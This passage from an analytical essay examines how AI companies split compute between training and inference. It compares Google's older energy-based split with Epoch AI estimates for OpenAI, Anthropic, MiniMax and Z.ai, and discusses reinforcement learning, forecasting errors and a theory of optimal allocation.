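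Kumar and Manning acknowledge that public estimates vary widely, citing Epoch AI's GATE model, for which they report a training share of 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028. *GATE* (2025) simulates how automation could change the economy, and the split is a result of the simulation. A hypothetical planner divides computing between training and inference to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. More training lets AI perform more kinds of task, and more inference lets it perform more of them at once. Within limits, each can replace the other, and ten times as much training has the same effect as between 10 and 100 times as much inference.

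A planner who cares about output far in the future has more reason to train heavily at first than a company that needs revenue this year. The 90% figure is what would be best under GATE's assumptions, which users can change, so it is weak evidence of what companies did in 2024.

None of these three forecasts takes its split from Google. The table applies their shares, and Google's, to the same budget of 10²⁸ FLOP, Dean's figure for a leading company in 2025.

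| Assumption | Training share | Training compute (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GATE for 2024 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Epoch AI, GATE for 2028 | 70% | 7.0 |
| Google's split, if inference uses twice the energy per operation | 57% | 5.7 |
| Google's split, if energy per operation is equal | 40% | 4.0 |
| Dean, 2024 to 2026 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Kumar and Manning, 2027 and 2028 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Google's split, if inference uses half the energy per operation | 25% | 2.5 |
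| Dean, end of 2027 | 20% | 2.0 |

Raising the training share from 40% to 90% multiplies training compute by 2.25. Kumar and Manning expect total AI computing to grow about 4.1 times a year, so this equals about seven months of growth. A forecaster who assumed 40% when the true share was 90% would predict that training compute reaches each level about seven months later than it does. Not knowing the energy per operation causes an error of about the same size, because Google's training share could be anywhere from 25% to 57% of operations in these examples. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises from 24 at the end of 2026 to 47 a year later, so a seven-month error during 2027 would change the count by roughly 13 models.

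## Whether the split still describes AI companies

Google does not seem to have published a split between training and inference since 2022, although its electricity use has nearly tripled since 2020. It used 43.6 TWh in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*, up from 15.4 TWh in 2020. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) puts the rise in 2025 alone at 37%.

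If Google's other energy use had stayed at its 2020 level, machine learning would have used about 30 TWh in 2025, at least 13 times as much as in 2020. That figure is almost certainly too high, because Google's other services have presumably grown too. But even a third of it would be more than four times the energy that Patterson and colleagues divided between training and inference.

### What Google has published since

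Google's energy totals do not separate training from inference. New Project Media reports that Google's 2025 figure combines data centres with offices and other facilities, although data centres account for over 97% of it. The schedule attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* gives a single total for energy consumption, 44.0 TWh, which is slightly higher than that figure because it includes fuels. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* cover clean energy contracts, emissions, waste and water, but not the split of machine learning electricity between training and inference.

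Google has disclosed more about single prompts. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) estimated that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. (Jeff Dean is Google's chief scientist, not the Dean of the AI 2027 forecast.) Their figure includes host processors, memory, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and data-centre overheads. Counting only the active accelerators would give 0.10 watt-hours, less than half as much.

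The figure can't be used to calculate the split between training and inference because it omits training and covers only a small part of inference. Even a billion such prompts a day would use 0.09 TWh a year, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for all of Google's inference in 2020. Most of Google's inference must happen in other products, such as search and advertising, for which Google has published no comparable figure.

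Multiplying a median by the number of prompts also doesn't give their total energy use. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a tenth, long and difficult, uses 10, the median is still 0.24 but the average is 1.2. Vahdat and Dean report that the median fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, so one month's figure is a poor estimate for the year around it.

Google has also disclosed how it divides its computing between businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud. The rest goes to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and to internal uses such as recommendation systems. Both halves contain training and inference. For example, Cloud runs Gemini for businesses, which is inference, and also rents chips to companies such as Anthropic that train models on them. Epoch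 AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Google's finance chief did not specify whether the half referred to power, money or computing capacity.

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes roughly 40% of all Google's compute, which is the closest available figure to a current training share for the company. It is close to the old two-fifths, but it excludes the training of advertising models and anything that cloud customers train. Epoch AI doubts the estimate because, if Cloud takes half and DeepMind's training takes 40%, only 10% remains for the consumer version of Gemini, search, advertising, YouTube and everything else inside Google.

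Alphabet's spending on shared AI research weakly suggests, by Epoch AI's reasoning, that DeepMind used the equivalent of about a million H100 chips for research and development at the end of 2025. That would be about 30% of the roughly 3.4 million Google had in operation, and other training at Google would add to it. A training share of 40% is therefore quite possible today, but so is a much higher one.

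Meta's GPU use is similarly hard to divide into training and inference. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that Meta used 50 to 60% of its GPUs for recommendation systems and the rest for frontier AI, but each part includes both kinds of work. For example, Meta trains its recommendation models on thousands of GPUs and then runs them trillions of times a day.

### Splits at OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese companies

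Companies that mainly develop and sell language models are easier to compare with Google's old figure, because some of their spending is public through news reports and share prospectuses. Epoch AI divides this spending into compute for inference and compute for research and development. The research and development category is close to Google's broad definition of training, which also included experiments, but Epoch AI's split is measured in money rather than energy.

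According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, while research and development had taken the larger share in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Its total cloud bill that year was reportedly $6.8 billion. If the remainder was all inference, the inference share rose from about 26% to about 50% in one year, whereas Google's split had stayed the same for three years.

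The 2025 figure also depends on whose chips it includes. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI's totals probably exclude that work. Epoch AI thinks the chips used for it could add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's fleet. Counting that full quarter as inference would raise the inference share from 50% to 60%, the same as Google's.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Inference's share is therefore 40%, the reverse of Google's split. Epoch AI calls the estimate "somewhat speculative", and the inference figure is the weaker of the two. Epoch AI derived it from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, treating the remaining 60% of revenue as the cost of inference compute. If that 60% included other costs of serving customers, the true inference share would be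 smaller.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, might have provided better figures, but press accounts of it give compute as a single total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for the first half of 2026, and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. After the filing was amended on 2 November, Sacra's *Anthropic* lists $9.9 billion for the third quarter and notes that this includes more than the cost of serving customers.

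The 2025 estimate doesn't fit the new totals. If inference had still cost 60% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would have come to $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure. Inference must therefore have cost a smaller share of revenue, but that share can't be calculated from the filing's totals. If it was 40%, inference would account for 69% of the quarter's compute and infrastructure expense, and if it was 30%, 52%. Either would be a large increase on inference's share of that expense in 2025.

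The most reliable numbers come from two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Both spent far more on development than on inference. But other companies can run the models that MiniMax and Z.ai publish, and the two developers' accounts don't include that inference.

The table compares these splits with Google's. All the figures except Google's come from Epoch AI's data, and the 2024 figure for OpenAI combines two of Epoch's estimates.

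| Company | Period | Unit | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2019, 2020 and 2021 | Energy | 60% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Spending | about 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Spending | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Spending | about 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | Spending | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | Spending | 5% |

None of the language model developers reached Google's 60% in these periods. Converting spending to energy would probably widen the gap, because serving chips spend more time idle. If serving chips use 70% as much energy as training chips, OpenAI's even split of spending in 2025 would put inference at 41% of energy. These companies were spending heavily on their next models while their revenue was still catching up. Google already had billions of users in 2019, and most of its machine learning served established products.

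### Running models in order to train them

The boundary between training and inference was already somewhat unclear in Google's count, and developers now do much more work that could be counted as either. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The chip runs inference to produce the attempts, but their only purpose is training. The same is true of synthetic data, which one model writes so that another can learn from it.

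Denain and Wu treat reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy" and assume that it uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. They assume that ordinary training runs at 15 to 35% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate. For reinforcement learning they give 5 to 20% in one place and 1 to 10% in another, which suggests that outsiders know little about it.

An invented budget shows how much the labels matter. A company spends 50 of its 100 units of compute on serving users, 15 on generating synthetic data, 15 on reinforcement learning and 20 on other experiments and training. Ten of the 15 units for reinforcement learning go to producing attempts.

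| What counts as inference | Inference share |
|---|---|
| Serving users only | 50% |
| Serving users and producing attempts in reinforcement learning | 60% |
| All of the above and generating synthetic data | 75% |

The company has done the same work in each row. In general, if serving users takes a share *s* of compute and a fraction *g* of the remainder goes to running models, relabelling that work as inference raises the inference share from *s* to *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. Since Google's labelling rule is unknown, repeating its old count today could give a very different result from Epoch AI's method, which sorts spending by purpose.

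"Training" can also mean only the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. GLaM's tiny share of Google's training energy fits the same pattern. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo 02, and all three figures are shares of spending. Chips are busier during final runs than during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

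In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs and about $1.8 billion on inference. If only final runs count as training, inference was nearly 80% of the total. With all research and development included, it was 26%. This difference in scope may explain some of the disagreement between published splits. A forecaster can't work out the size of the largest training run from Google's two-fifths share for training or from any of the shares in the first table.

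### Why the two might stay comparable

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil gave a theoretical reason to expect neither training nor inference to dominate. A developer can often get the same quality of output either by training a model more or by using more compute each time it runs. For example, the developer can train a small model on extra data so that each answer takes little compute, or have a less trained model make several attempts and choose the best.

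Suppose a company spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training lets it do the same job with a tenth of the inference, it can spend 10 on each and cut its total from 101 to 20. A company with the opposite imbalance can save just as much by training less.

The trade need not be one for one. Let β orders of magnitude more training save α orders of magnitude of inference, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Starting from training compute *T* and inference compute *I*, the company can move along the trade by any amount *t* without changing the quality, and its total is then

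10^(β*t*) × *T* + 10^(−α*t*) × *I*.

If the starting point is already the cheapest, a tiny step in either direction must leave the total unchanged. Setting the derivative at *t* = 0 to zero gives β*T* = α*I*, and so

inference share = *I* / (*T* + *I*) = β / (α + β).

An inference share of 60% requires β/α = 1.5. At that ratio, making up for a 1% cut in inference takes about 1.5% more training. With 60 units of inference and 40 of training, the cut saves 0.6 units and the extra training uses 0.6, so shifting between the two doesn't reduce the total.

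Erdil takes the size of the trade from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who concluded that each technique can save about one order of magnitude on one side for "somewhat more than" one on the other. Erdil ignores the "somewhat more" and gets parity, but taking it literally gives a range. If saving one order of magnitude on either side requires 1.5 more on the other, a company has no reason to move from any inference share between 40% and 60%. The conclusion that the two sides should be similar in size is much more robust than any exact share, because a tenfold imbalance would need α and β to differ by a factor of ten.

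The argument assumes that the developer knows how much demand there will be for a model, can shift compute freely between training and inference, and pays the same for an operation in either. It also assumes that the developer can still reduce inference compute by using more compute for training. Once a company has used every known way to save inference compute, demand can keep growing until inference takes up most of its compute. Erdil considers this the most plausible way for the argument to fail. Memory limits on inference and the falling price of compute also complicate the argument, but Erdil expects them to matter less.

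Google's 60% is compatible with this theory but does little to support it. Nobody has measured β/α for Google's models, and every possible inference share corresponds to some value of that ratio, so calculating a ratio of 1.5 from the 60% doesn't test the theory. The formula also concerns operations, while Google measured energy. And it balances a model's training against that model's use, whereas the two-fifths of Google's machine learning energy that didn't go to inference included research and continuous updates for thousands of unrelated models.

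Growth also complicates the split, because a company trains this year's model for next year's users. Suppose a company uses as much compute to train each model as to serve it, serves each model the year after training it, and doubles the compute per model every year. In a year when it uses 1 unit of compute to serve the old model, it uses 2 to train the new one. Inference is then a third of that year's compute, even though it is half of each model's total.

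OpenAI's inference share rose from 26% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, probably because demand from its users was catching up with what it had already spent on research. That is far more likely than a change in the technical ratio β/α, which would have had to nearly triple to produce the same rise under the formula.
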